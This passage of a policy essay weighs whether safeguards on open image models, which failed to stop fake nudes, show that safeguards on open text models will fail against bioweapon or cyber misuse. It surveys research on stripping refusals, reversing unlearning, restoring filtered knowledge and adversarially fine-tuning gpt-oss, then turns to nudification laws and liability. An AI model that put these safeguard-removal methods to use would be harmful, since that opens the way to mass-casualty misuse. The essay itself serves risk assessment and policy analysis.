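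By the same reasoning, if a step had probability *p* before the evidence, new evidence about that step can multiply the forecast by at most 1/*p*, and only if it makes the step certain. The limit is 1.1 times for a step that already seemed 90% likely, 2 times for an even chance, and 10 times for a step that seemed only 10% likely. The record should therefore make people who trusted safeguards on open models much more worried, and people who already expected them to fail, including most of the critics, only slightly more worried.

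Even 1.4 is a high estimate, because it assumes that what happened to image models shows for certain what will happen to a model that contains knowledge about pathogens. The two may have quite different safeguards. If the record raised the forecaster's 70% only to 85%, the forecast would rise by a factor of about 1.2.

The bound limits only the ratio, and a small ratio can still matter a great deal when an attack would kill many people. If the attack in the example would kill ten million people, the rise from 0.21% to 0.30% adds 9,000 expected deaths. The forecast also has no corresponding limit on how far it can fall, because the whole product is zero if any step is impossible. Good evidence that some safeguard survives release could therefore lower a forecast by far more than the failure of Stable Diffusion's filter could raise it.

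### When one lesson bears on several steps

The bound holds only if the evidence changes a single factor, and it may change more than one. The record of nudification also shows how easily modified models reach people who could not have made them. If the record raised the third probability from 0.5 to 0.8 as well as making the second certain, the forecast would rise from 0.21% to 0.48%, or about 2.3 times. Evidence about two steps can multiply the forecast by at most one over the product of their earlier probabilities, here 1/(0.7 × 0.5), or about 2.9.

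The bound can also fail if the steps are correlated and the forecaster multiplied their probabilities as if the steps were independent. Suppose society is equally likely to be careless or careful about AI. In a careless society, safeguards fail with 95% probability and later defences with 50%. In a careful one, the figures are 45% and 10%. Multiplying the averages, 70% and 30%, gives a 21% chance that both fail. The correct figure is 26%, because the two failures tend to happen in the same society. Learning that the safeguards have failed is also evidence of carelessness, so it raises the chance that the later defences fail from 30% to about 37%. A forecaster who started from 21% would then have to multiply her estimate by 1.8, instead of the usual 1.4 if she had started from 26%.

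*Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"* (Cox, 2008) criticized formulas that agencies used to protect American infrastructure. One of the main problems with such formulas is correlation between their terms. Attackers also react to setbacks. A group turned away by one supplier will try another, so the steps don't fail at a steady rate as machine parts can.

The critic's best chance of getting more than a factor of 1.4 out of the record is to argue for correlation, meaning that the failures around image models have a cause that also weakens the defences against catastrophe. Such a cause might be competition that pushes developers to release early, or governments that act late. This is plausible for developers, some of whom make both image and language models. It is harder to see why a startup's carelessness in 2022 would be good evidence about vaccine stockpiles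 or customer checks at a DNA synthesis company.

### Two cases of marginal risk

The product gives the chance of a catastrophe in which someone uses an open model. It does not give the number of catastrophes that openness would cause, since some of those attackers might have succeeded anyway with a closed model or older tools. Kapoor and colleagues call the added risk marginal risk, and propose six steps for assessing it:

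1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that exist without them.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, given those defences.
5. Ask how easily society could defend itself against the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

The paper applied these steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. It then worked through two cases and reached opposite results for the two.

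Their first case was digitally altered intimate imagery. Tools for making it already existed, and so did some defences, such as a nonprofit that coordinates the removal of known images across platforms. Open models still added considerably to the risk, because once someone has fine-tuned a model on a particular person, people with no expertise can make pictures of her. New defences looked hard to build, partly because better safeguards on future models would not affect those already released.

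The second case was automated vulnerability detection, which means using software to find security holes in other software. The researchers judged the marginal risk to be low. Attackers have an advantage, since they need only one hole while defenders have to close them all. But automated tools for this were decades old, and defenders could run them first and patch what they found. Language models were also already helping defenders test more of their code. In early 2024, the researchers knew of no evidence that malicious users had successfully automated this work with open models. Closed models offered limited protection, because looking for security holes is usually legitimate and a developer can't easily tell which customers mean harm.

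The abuse of image models and the use of open models in cyberattacks involved the same properties of openness, but the results differed because of the existing tools, the defences and the people involved. This seriously weakens any inference from the abuse of image models to a high risk of cyberattacks, because the inference relies on the properties that the two cases share.

The risk from cyberattacks may no longer be low. The 2024 assessment assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. These assumptions look much weaker now. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), reports of malicious actors using AI in cyberattacks have become more frequent and detailed, and the best open-weight models are less than a year behind the best closed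 ones on prominent benchmarks. Zhang notes that Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from general release because of its hacking abilities, and that experts in an early poll leaned towards thinking that AI favours attackers, at least in the short term. If open models reach the level of Mythos in a year or so, defenders will have had only about a year to patch the vulnerabilities it can find.

Some developers of open models are trying to preserve the defenders' lead. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which the Chinese company Z.AI co-wrote, describes how Z.AI gave vetted security partners access to its model GLM-5.3 before publishing the weights. Whether such a head start is long enough depends on how quickly people install patches, and hospitals and water utilities are often slow. The marginal cyber risk from open models is probably higher than in 2024, but nobody has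 shown by how much. An expert poll is weak evidence, and a dangerous closed model shows only what open models may soon be able to do.

The assessment of intimate imagery has held up better, but the marginal risk depends on which closed model is used for comparison. Open image models add a lot of risk compared with DALL-E 2 but less compared with Grok. Kapoor and colleagues had warned against assuming that closed models are inherently safe, and Grok is an example of one that isn't.

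### A baseline that rises with every release

Critics of marginal risk object that it can hide a growing danger. If each new model only has to be about as safe as existing models, every release raises the baseline for the next. Under a rule that lets each release add up to 10% to the existing risk, ten releases could raise the risk to 2.6 times its starting level, and twenty could raise it to 6.7 times, without any of them breaking the rule. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes this danger and finds that developers are inconsistent about whether they compare a new model with a world without modern AI or with the most dangerous models already available.

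OpenAI used the second kind of comparison when it released gpt-oss in August 2025, deciding that the model was not substantially more dangerous than existing ones, open or closed. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* calls this a moving target, and adds that within weeks DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability without comparable evaluations. Those models could then become part of the baseline for the next release.

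Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks refer to their competitors' models in this way. Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks, for example, allowed them to relax their own safeguards if a rival released an equally capable model with weaker ones. The argument is that the danger already exists, so a second such model adds little. For misuse, this is true only if attackers know about the rival's model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from combining the two. Williams and colleagues consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold. They add that no regulator would let an aviation company lower its safety standards because a competitor had killed more passengers. The LessWrong post *marginal risk is bs* objects on moral grounds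 that "everyone else is doing it" is a poor excuse for endangering everyone's lives, and that it undermines attempts to agree on something better.

A new open image model that can depict nudity adds almost nothing to the supply of fake nudes today, because Stable Diffusion 1.x and its many descendants are already on people's computers. But compared with 2021, open image models as a group have added an enormous amount. A regulator who judged each model only by what it added to those already available would have rejected the original Stable Diffusion, since nothing comparable was freely available, but would approve every later release. This comparison is therefore most misleading when danger increases in small steps.

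The two comparisons serve different purposes. A developer deciding whether withholding a particular model would help should compare it with what attackers can already get. A government that wants to know how much danger open release has created needs a fixed baseline. Kapoor and colleagues ask for something close to this, because their second and third steps describe the world without open models. Under their method, earlier open models can't be used to make a new one's risk look smaller, although the baseline can still rise as closed models improve.

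A fixed baseline also needs a limit. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) says companies or regulators must first set a stable threshold of tolerable risk, or a series of small increases may lead them to release something unacceptably dangerous. It also says better defences could keep marginal risk low even as models improve, so total risk doesn't have to rise with every release. This seems right, and it means marginal risk can still be a useful measure. But in practice the limit is still mostly missing. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* says nobody had yet set out risk thresholds specific to open-weight models, and it leaves its own threshold to a holistic judgement.

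### When a mechanism carries over

This leaves open whether the lesson about safeguards applies to other kinds of models. Philosophers of science have studied this problem mostly in medicine and social policy, where researchers test something in one population and want to use it in another. In *Across the Boundaries* (2008), Daniel Steel describes a circularity that threatens any such inference. To know that a result from rats applies to humans, researchers have to know that the two are alike in the relevant respects, but if they knew that much about humans, they would hardly need to study rats.

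Steel's solution is to compare the mechanism only at the stages where the two cases are likely to differ. One of his examples is aflatoxin, a poison from mould that causes liver cancer in rats far more readily than in mice. The animals differ in how well they detoxify it, so a researcher can compare that stage in rats, mice and humans to learn which animal is the better guide to humans, without first knowing how often the poison gives people cancer.

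Nancy Cartwright adds that a cause usually produces its effect only when certain other conditions, which she calls support factors, are present. In *Evidence-Based Policy* (2012), she and Jeremy Hardie discuss a programme in Tamil Nadu, India, that taught mothers how to feed their children better. It appeared to work there, but a similar programme in Bangladesh had little effect. One explanation is that in many Bangladeshi households the husband did the shopping and the mother-in-law decided who ate what, so teaching the mother changed little. Evidence that something worked in one place supports a prediction about another only if the support factors are present there too.

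Cartwright's point is a strong reason not to infer from image models that a failed safeguard would also lead to harm in the case of weapons. An unguarded image model leads to a fake nude because the user already has everything else needed: a photograph, a computer and a motive. For a biological attack, the corresponding support factors include a laboratory, materials, practical skill and the willingness to kill a great many people. A model might replace some of the skill, and researchers try to measure this in uplift trials, but the fake nudes are not evidence that it can.

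Steel's method is better suited to the failure of the safeguards themselves. Several stages of this failure are the same for image and language models, since users can delete a separate filter or fine-tune the model in both. Users can also see at once whether the change has worked, because the model either produces the forbidden picture or text or refuses.

When a developer leaves an ability out of a model, knowledge of how to make a pathogen is probably harder to restore than the ability to make sexual images. Sexual images are plentiful online, and a hobbyist who trains a model on them can judge the result at a glance. Good data on making a dangerous pathogen are much scarcer, some of the necessary knowledge may never have been written down, and an amateur can't tell a correct protocol from a plausible wrong one by reading it. The record of image models is therefore a fairly good reason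 to expect people to remove refusals from language models, but a much weaker reason to expect them to restore missing knowledge. How much harder that is has to be tested on language models directly.

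## Whether safeguards on released text models fail in the same way

Researchers have tested safeguards on language models directly, so critics don't have to rely on an analogy with image models for this part of their argument. The results mostly support the critics when the safeguard is a filter or a trained refusal, but they are less clear for attempts to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model in the first place.

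### Filters and refusals

Anyone who holds the weights can switch off a separate filter, as users did with Stable Diffusion. A text model, by contrast, learns to refuse when developers train it on examples of requests it should turn down, so this safeguard is part of the model itself.

The holder can also retrain the model. Refusal training seems mostly to teach a model when to withhold an answer without removing the underlying knowledge, so a fairly small amount of further training can bring the answer back.

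In their survey of open technical problems, Casper and colleagues report that developers and hobbyists have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. They also report that researchers have found some variants built for malicious tasks. These models are the closest text equivalent to the sexual image models on Civitai.

Several research groups have tried to build sturdier safeguards, mainly through "unlearning", which means training a finished model to lose particular knowledge. Developers of these methods often report that they withstand fine-tuning on thousands of hostile examples. But when other researchers attack the same methods, the best last several hundred training steps (each a small adjustment of the weights) and many fail within dozens, according to Casper and colleagues. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* adds that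 fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse unlearning, and calls the technical safeguards for open-weight models immature.

Some of these safeguards can be lost through harmless further training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested circuit breaking, one of the strongest methods of this kind, which scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous topics. It quickly stopped working when they trained the model further on ordinary Wikipedia articles. A company that adapts an open model to its own documents could accidentally remove the protection.

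Few developers report checking whether their safeguards survive tampering. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports of ten popular families of open-weight language models released in 2025, one from each of the organisations with the most downloads. None of the reports mentioned training the model to resist tampering, and only OpenAI's, for gpt-oss, described testing the effects of tampering. The other developers may have done more than they reported.

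The critics are right that refusals fail, but the evidence for this comes from text models. The fake nudes made with image models don't add to it, because none of Stable Diffusion's safeguards was a trained refusal.

### What gpt-oss could do once it stopped refusing

A model without refusals is dangerous only to the extent that it knows or can do something dangerous. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough public attempt to measure this. The researchers worked at OpenAI and studied the company's own gpt-oss-120b before its release. They took the role of an attacker who had machine-learning expertise, good training infrastructure and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who couldn't train such a model from scratch.

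They first trained the model until it refused almost no unsafe requests, and found that it kept its general abilities. They then tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and hacking through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and a reward strengthens whatever worked.

Refusals can hide what a model is able to do. On one biology test, made up of long written questions about creating biological threats, the released gpt-oss scored zero because it always refused, while the modified version beat the human experts' baseline of about 20%. According to Wallace and colleagues, most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and giving the model a web browser. The modified version still fell short of experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, although the researchers had built training data for that skill.

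OpenAI compared the modified gpt-oss with a version of o3, its closed model, that did not refuse requests. The modified gpt-oss scored one point higher on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and lower on the other three. On further tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, the two models were about equal on average. OpenAI had rated o3 below its "High" level for biology, the point at which a model would give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) records that an internal safety group concluded the modified gpt-oss was also below "High", for both biology and hacking.

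gpt-oss had never refused any of the hacking test tasks, so there was no refusal to remove. Training it on 264 practice challenges helped only slightly, if at all. In five simulated computer networks, every model scored 0% unless the researchers gave it hints. Most of the failures came from general weaknesses. The model managed its time badly, struggled with its tools and gave up on promising approaches too soon. A generally more capable model, such as Anthropic's Mythos, would probably not share them. The cyber result from August 2025 is therefore a poor guide to open models now.

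The study has other limits, most of which Wallace and colleagues acknowledge. Their training data was small and covered only some of the relevant skills. Most of the tests were harmless stand-ins for the difficult stages of an attack. They did not modify the rival open models in the same way, so they probably underestimated those models and made gpt-oss look more advanced by comparison than it was. OpenAI also had a commercial interest in a reassuring result. It still deserves some credit for testing a modified version, because the released version, which refuses harmful requests, would have scored zero on the most alarming test.

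The refusals failed completely and OpenAI still judged the model to be below its threshold, which is the important result for the critics' argument. That judgment applies to one model at one time, and Wallace and colleagues expect that even small open models may reach the "High" level if progress continues at a similar pace.

### Leaving the knowledge out

Removing a model's refusals exposes only what the model learned in training, which is the reason for filtering the training data. O'Brien and colleagues examined how well filtering works when someone tries to put the missing knowledge back.

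They trained several language models of 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights) on different versions of the same data. For the strictest version, they removed every document that contained two or more terms from a list associated with hazardous biology. This removed about 8% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9% in the final phase, many of them harmless.

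The researchers measured the effect of filtering with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about facts that are not dangerous themselves but tend to go with dangerous expertise. A model can get 46% of these questions right by always picking the longest answer, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. They also added a harder format in which the model evaluates each answer separately. The filtered models did no better than chance in that format. Filtering did not noticeably reduce their general knowledge.

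The researchers then attacked their own models, fine-tuning them for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of scientific text related to biological threats. The filtered models withstood this for more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after training. Further training on Wikipedia, which had undone circuit breaking, restored none of the missing knowledge.

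However, filtered models could still use information supplied to them, and they did well when the researchers gave them a passage containing the answer. Circuit breaking helped, but none of the defences, alone or together, withstood a combined attack. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right passage could read it without a model's help. This is only partly reassuring, since a novice may not understand the passage. On the other hand, experts are better than novices at finding answers online, and models that know a subject may likewise be better at it than models that don't. As far as Casper and colleagues know, nobody has tested this directly in large models.

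The gpt-oss study also suggests that filtering can achieve very little. OpenAI had removed some hazardous material and roughly halved the data from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not reduced this way, and found no clear difference in biology. Halving the data on a subject is a much weaker measure than removing nearly all of it, because a model can learn the same fact from half as many documents. Knowing that a developer filtered its data is therefore of little use unless the developer also reports how much it removed and what the model could do afterwards.

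### Whether filtering works in larger models

The *Deep Ignorance* models were small, at 6.9 billion parameters, and were not competitive with others of their size. Larger models might infer the missing knowledge from the text that remained after filtering. Two studies from 2026 examined how the effect of filtering changes with model size, but both used even smaller models.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) describes an attempt to keep medical knowledge out of models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. Rathi and Radford chose medicine because models that small know too little about weapons to test. They removed individual words and phrases from the training data rather than whole documents. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened as the models grew. At the largest size, the filtered model was about as good at medical text as an unfiltered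 one trained with 7,000 times less computing power, compared with only about 30 times less when whole documents were filtered.

The factor of 7,000 describes how little the model learned in training. Undoing the filter is much easier than that factor would imply, because an attacker can fine-tune on medical text alone. Rathi and Radford found that, at the largest model size, this took 13 times as much text as undoing a leading unlearning method. That is a real advantage, but the unlearning method is very easy to undo.

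The other study concerns protein language models, which learn patterns in the sequences of amino acids that make up proteins, as a chatbot learns patterns in text. Biologists use them to make predictions, such as what a mutation will do. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) compares models trained with and without viral proteins, at sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Filtering out viral proteins made the models worse at tasks involving viruses and left their other abilities almost unchanged, and the effect was again greater in larger models. But further training on the missing sequences restored nearly all of the lost performance, using less than $80 of computing time even for the largest model.

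The cost of restoring a model did rise with its size. If it kept rising in proportion, restoring a model a thousand times larger than the biggest one in the study would cost between $50,000 and $80,000. This is a crude extrapolation from protein models, but it suggests how much protection size alone could provide. That cost would deter most amateurs but would be a minor obstacle for a government or a well-funded group.

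### The price of the missing data

Maiwald and colleagues also estimated that reversing the safeguard in O'Brien and colleagues' *Deep Ignorance* would cost about $50 for a single run. They treat 10,000 fine-tuning steps as roughly the number needed to recover the lost performance, whereas O'Brien and colleagues present it as how long their models resisted. The difference hardly matters at this price. As O'Brien and colleagues admit, anyone able to fine-tune a model for a hundred steps can almost certainly afford a few thousand more.

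O'Brien and colleagues hope that the difficulty of getting training data will hold attackers back. The $50 covers only the computing, for an attacker who already has suitable text to train on. WMDP's datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to create, from which O'Brien and colleagues infer that good training material could cost tens of thousands of dollars and a lot of experts' time. If so, the data would cost hundreds of times as much as the computing. WMDP is also a harmless substitute, and hazardous material should be harder to assemble. For viral proteins, however, most of the relevant data is already public, which is a large part of why restoring the protein models was so cheap.

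Sexual images are more like the proteins in this respect, because the training data is plentiful. But OpenAI's researchers thought a novice would lack the expertise to assemble some of their biology datasets. The comparison between nudity and weapons knowledge is therefore plausible, but parts of it are better supported than others.

It is well established that strict data filtering outlasts refusals and unlearning in small models, and that it is easy to undo with suitable data. The idea that a shortage of such data would stop a serious attacker is conjecture. O'Brien and colleagues say that the link between the effort put into a dataset of this kind and its effect on a model is poorly understood. The shortage might also matter less than it seems, because one capable group could pay for the data and publish the restored model for everybody.

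The evidence on image models is also incomplete, because nobody seems to have measured how much effort it takes to teach a model to produce nudity if it was trained without it. The few sexual models built on the filtered Stable Diffusion 2.x suggest that this is possible to some degree, but most people had no reason to try while version 1.x was available.

The same thing could easily happen with text. Someone who wants help with a pathogen doesn't need to restore the knowledge missing from a filtered model if an unfiltered one of similar ability is available. In the survey by Casper and colleagues, six of the ten developers mentioned some safety-related selection of training data, two of them in no more than three sentences, and four didn't mention it at all. One good unfiltered model could undo much of the benefit of everyone else's filtering. Preventing that would take agreement among the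 leading developers or a legal requirement.

### Which safeguards the lesson covers

| Safeguard | Image models | Text models | Does the lesson from images carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filter | Users switched off Stable Diffusion's | Anyone with the weights can do the same | Yes |
| Trained refusal | Not part of Stable Diffusion | Thousands of variants with safeguards disabled; almost no refusals left in OpenAI's test | Not needed, since the direct evidence is stronger |
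| Unlearning | Not part of Stable Diffusion | Several hundred training steps at best when outsiders attack it | Not needed, for the same reason |
| Light filtering of training data | People made sexual videos with Wan 2.x despite its stated filter | No clear effect on biology in gpt-oss | Probably |
| Strict filtering of training data | Few sexual models built on Stable Diffusion 2.x | Lasts much longer in small models, but cheap to undo with the right data | Only in part |

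"Safeguards fail after release" is a fair summary for filters, refusals and unlearning. For strict filtering of training data, it is about right if the missing data is easy to get, but too pessimistic if the data is hard to get.

Cyberattacks are a harder case than biology. A developer can remove most virology from a chatbot's training data and still have a product people want. But offensive hacking draws on much the same knowledge as defensive security and ordinary programming, and Casper and colleagues list whether filtering can separate such closely related abilities as an open question. If it can't, developers of open models would have only the safeguards that fail most easily. The critics' premise is therefore strongest for cyberattacks, although defenders also benefit most from having the same model when facing these attacks.

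In either field, when a refusal fails, whoever holds the weights can use all the knowledge in the model, but gains no knowledge beyond that. A forecaster should treat the removal of refusals from any popular open model as close to certain, and use other evidence to estimate how likely the remaining steps are.

The number of modified models is not evidence about those steps either. People have disabled the safeguards on thousands of text models, but most of them presumably wanted a chatbot that refused fewer requests, whether for fiction, for security work or because the refusals annoyed them, and would have done the same if there were no terrorists.

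## Whether law after the fact would work for catastrophic misuse

Advocates of open release rely on laws against misuse rather than on models' refusals, so the failure of refusals doesn't refute their argument. The argument holds only if those laws have made nudification manageable and would also work against people planning mass-casualty attacks.

### The new laws and lawsuits

The main American measure is the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025, which makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish a real or AI-made intimate image of an identifiable person without consent, if the publisher intends harm or causes it. Platforms must also remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request. Each violation can cost a platform up to $53,088, according to National Law Review's *FTC Begins Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026). The criminal offence applied immediately, but the removal duty only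 began on 19 May 2026.

The Act covers publishing an image but not making one, so it reaches nudification companies only indirectly. The FTC (2026), the consumer-protection agency that enforces the removal duty, sent warning letters to 12 of them in May. It objected that they gave victims no way to request removal, but didn't claim that offering the tool was itself illegal. Minnesota has tried to ban the technology directly, and xAI has sued to block the law. Masnick (2026), who has no sympathy for nudification apps or Grok, considers the law far too broad and clearly unconstitutional.

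Since 2 December 2026, the European Union has banned the sale, supply and use of AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. Systems with adequate safeguards are exempt. The maximum fine is €35 million or, for a company, up to 7% of its worldwide turnover (European Commission, *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*). Under the same law, if someone deliberately modifies an open model, for example by removing its safeguards, the result counts as a new system for which that person is liable (Köver, 2026, *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*).

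*EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain* (Seck and Maier, 2026), written when the ban was still a proposal, criticized lawmakers for not specifying which safeguards would be good enough. It also pointed out that the ban might not cover pictures of women in bikinis, which were common in the Grok episode. The Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027. The ban is stricter than the kind of law that advocates of open release usually have in mind, because a company can break it before anyone has made an image.

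The United Kingdom relies largely on its Online Safety Act, which requires websites to assess and reduce the risk that users will encounter illegal content. Ofcom, the regulator, announced its enforcement programme in March 2025 and has since sent formal information notices to 4chan and another large site that hosts sexual deepfakes, as Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro report in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026). The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 also made it an offence to create a fake intimate image of an adult without consent, even if the creator never shares it.

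San Francisco's City Attorney, David Chiu, brought the best-known lawsuit against providers. He told Indicator, in *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers*, that his office had served eight defendants and settled with two. He expected at least three others to lose by default and was still trying to serve one. One settlement, with Briver, brought $100,000 and a permanent injunction, according to Daily Journal's *San Francisco secures $100K settlement, injunction in deepfake pornography case* (2025). Meta has also sued a company behind a network of nudification apps, and ClothOff, one of the most notorious services, faces a separate suit, according to Indicator's *Exposing nudifier and undress apps*.

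### What happened to the abuse

Prosecutors have won some severe sentences. *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* (Cole, 2026) reported that James Strahler, an Ohio man, received 15 years in prison in September 2026. He had harassed at least six women with real and AI-made nudes and sent a fake pornographic video of one of them to her coworkers. K99.1FM's *Man accused of cyberstalking, creating AI-generated obscene material learns punishment* adds that he had more than 100 web-based AI models on his phone. But he had also pleaded guilty to cyberstalking and to producing obscene images of child abuse, so it is hard to tell from the length of his sentence what effect the new offence under the Take It Down Act had.

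Convictions for older offences can carry even longer sentences. In the same month, a Georgia judge sentenced Ronald Richardson, who had stocked drink machines in schools, to 40 years in prison and 20 on probation for sexual exploitation of children. According to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Man sentenced after using AI to make sexual images of minors* (2026), prosecutors found AI-made abuse material showing more than 150 victims, many of them local students.

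Authorities have also closed websites. In June 2026, American officials seized two domains that had published hundreds of thousands of fake sexual images and videos of famous women. Italian police had alerted the Americans, who shared evidence with France, and French police arrested a suspect in Nice, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women*. Chiu counted 11 nudification sites that had shut down, "at least in California". An earlier statement from the San Francisco City Attorney, *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography*, described the sites as offline or no longer accessible in the state, so some may still be open to customers elsewhere.

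None of this shows that there is less abuse. The best attempt to find out is a study by Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro of two events in spring 2025. The House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act on 28 April, and within a week MrDeepfakes shut down without a court order. CBS News' *AI-generated porn site Mr. Deepfakes shuts down after service provider pulls support* reported that the site closed because a critical service provider had withdrawn its support.

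The researchers tracked posts from November 2024 to September 2025 on three other sites with sexual deepfakes, including 4chan. To estimate what would have happened without the two events, they built a "synthetic control" for each site by combining its sections for other kinds of pornography so that their past activity matched that of the deepfake section. After the two events, deepfake activity on all three sites stayed at or above the level the controls predicted. Posts and requests increased, and in some cases new contributors appeared. The researchers conclude that the abuse moved to other sites instead of declining, and they found no sign that the sites were taking images down.

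The study is good evidence that passing the Act and closing MrDeepfakes did not quickly suppress the trade. It is weaker evidence that users moved between sites. On one of the three sites the increase began before the House vote, and deepfake tools were improving anyway, so comparing the sites with ordinary pornography can't fully isolate the effect of the Act and the closure. The data also end before anyone had been convicted under the Act and more than seven months before the removal duty began, so the study measures how people reacted to the prospect of enforcement.

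Visits to the tools did not fall in that period either. Mantzarlis (2025), in *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year*, found that ten leading nudification sites received more than 10 million visits in October 2025, 4% more than six months earlier. ClothOff's main domain had 1.98 million, over twice its monthly average from December 2024 to May 2025. This is partly because other companies kept doing business with the tools' operators. Meta, for instance, ran at least 9,156 advertisements for 11 such tools in under three months, and the report counted more than 25,000 on Meta's platforms that year. Lakatos and Mantzarlis, in *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions*, call the industry "remarkably resilient".

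There is almost no outcome data for the newer measures. Nobody seems to have published before-and-after figures for the American removal duty or the British measures, although ISD could still reach 163 of the 181 nudification sites on its list from the UK on 1 April 2026. The EU ban is only days old. These laws may work, and fines of 7% of turnover should at least make large companies more careful. But the advocates claim that the law has already brought this harm under tolerable control, and the available evidence is mostly against that claim.

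### When liability works less well than regulation

Even if the new laws do eventually succeed, it doesn't follow that similar ones would work for a catastrophe. The economist Steven Shavell developed the standard framework for choosing between liability, which makes people pay for harm they have caused, and regulation, which tells them in advance what to do. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, an article that appeared in a law journal the following year, identifies four considerations:

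- whether the people creating a risk know more about it than the regulator does;
- whether they could pay for all the harm they might do;
- whether they might escape a lawsuit;
- how much each system costs to run.

Liability deters harm by making the injurer pay for it, so it fails when the injurer would not pay in full. Suppose a company with assets of $100 million could cause a $10 billion disaster, and a $50,000 precaution would reduce the probability of the disaster by one in 10,000. The precaution is worth $1 million to society ($10 billion divided by 10,000), so the company ought to take it. But the company can lose no more than its $100 million, so the precaution is worth only $10,000 to its owners. If there is also an even chance that nobody could prove the company responsible, it is worth only $5,000 to them. A company that cares only about money will not spend $50,000 to avoid an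 expected loss of $5,000.

Economists use the term "judgment-proof problem" for cases where liable people can't pay the damages they owe. A later survey of accident law by Shavell covers the problem. Compulsory insurance would help, but only up to the amount an insurer can pay.

| Consideration | Nudification | Mass-casualty attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ability to pay | Most users have little money, but some companies can pay penalties | The damage would far exceed an attacker's wealth, and probably the developer's |
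| Chance of escaping a lawsuit | High for some operators, though victims and published images provide leads | An attacker may die or stay hidden, and investigators may never learn which model helped |
| Knowledge of the risk | Users and providers know perfectly well what they are doing | Developers know their models, while governments may know more about weapons and attackers |
| Cost of running the system | Many small cases, some with defendants who are hard to find | Few court cases, but testing applies to every dangerous model, including those nobody would have misused |

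The first two rows are the strongest case against relying on liability for catastrophes. A payment of $100,000 matters to a small nudification business, but it would be negligible after an attack with a million victims. Some nudification victims in the Georgia case already face a version of this problem. They are suing PepsiCo as well as Richardson, presumably because a large company can pay damages that he can't. Victims of a mass-casualty attack carried out with an open model might have no such company to sue, especially if the developer is small or in another country.

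Identifying the model would be difficult too, because the attacker could have run it privately and deleted it. If he had used several models along with textbooks and his own training, a court would have to decide whether any one model had made a difference.

The other two rows are less one-sided. Developers often know more about their models than officials do, which is a reason to make them liable and let them choose their own precautions. But that knowledge helps only if developers use it, and few report having tested what their models can do after tampering. Liability leads to court costs only after harm occurs, while a testing requirement burdens every developer it covers. That burden would be modest if the requirement covered only the few companies that train the most capable models, but much heavier if it covered every hobbyist who publishes a variant.

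Shavell thought that activities with significant hazards to health or the environment should usually face direct constraints. This supports some kind of prior regulation, though not necessarily a ban on releasing weights, since a government could require testing or control dangerous materials instead. In Shavell's companion model, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), regulation falls short because the regulator has imperfect information, and liability falls short because injurers may not be sued or able to pay. Using both is generally better in the model than using either alone.

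### Repetition and deterrence

Shavell's analysis is about accidents and civil damages, but nudification and terrorism are deliberate, and the state can imprison people who have no money. Prison therefore solves part of the judgment-proof problem, which is that damages don't deter people who can't pay them. It can't solve all of it, because punishment has a maximum. Richardson theoretically faced more than 2,000 years in prison, but nobody can serve more than a lifetime. Someone who already expects to spend his life in prison for killing ten people therefore risks no further punishment by killing ten thousand.

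Prison also deters only people who care about their own future. The prosecutor in Strahler's case hoped the sentence would warn others, which is reasonable because many men who make fake nudes have jobs and families to lose. The same warning would have little effect on an attacker who is ready to die. A criminal group that breaks into hospitals for ransom, though, wants to enjoy the money, and a government has to consider retaliation. Deterrence is therefore more useful against some cyberattacks than against a suicidal group with a pathogen.

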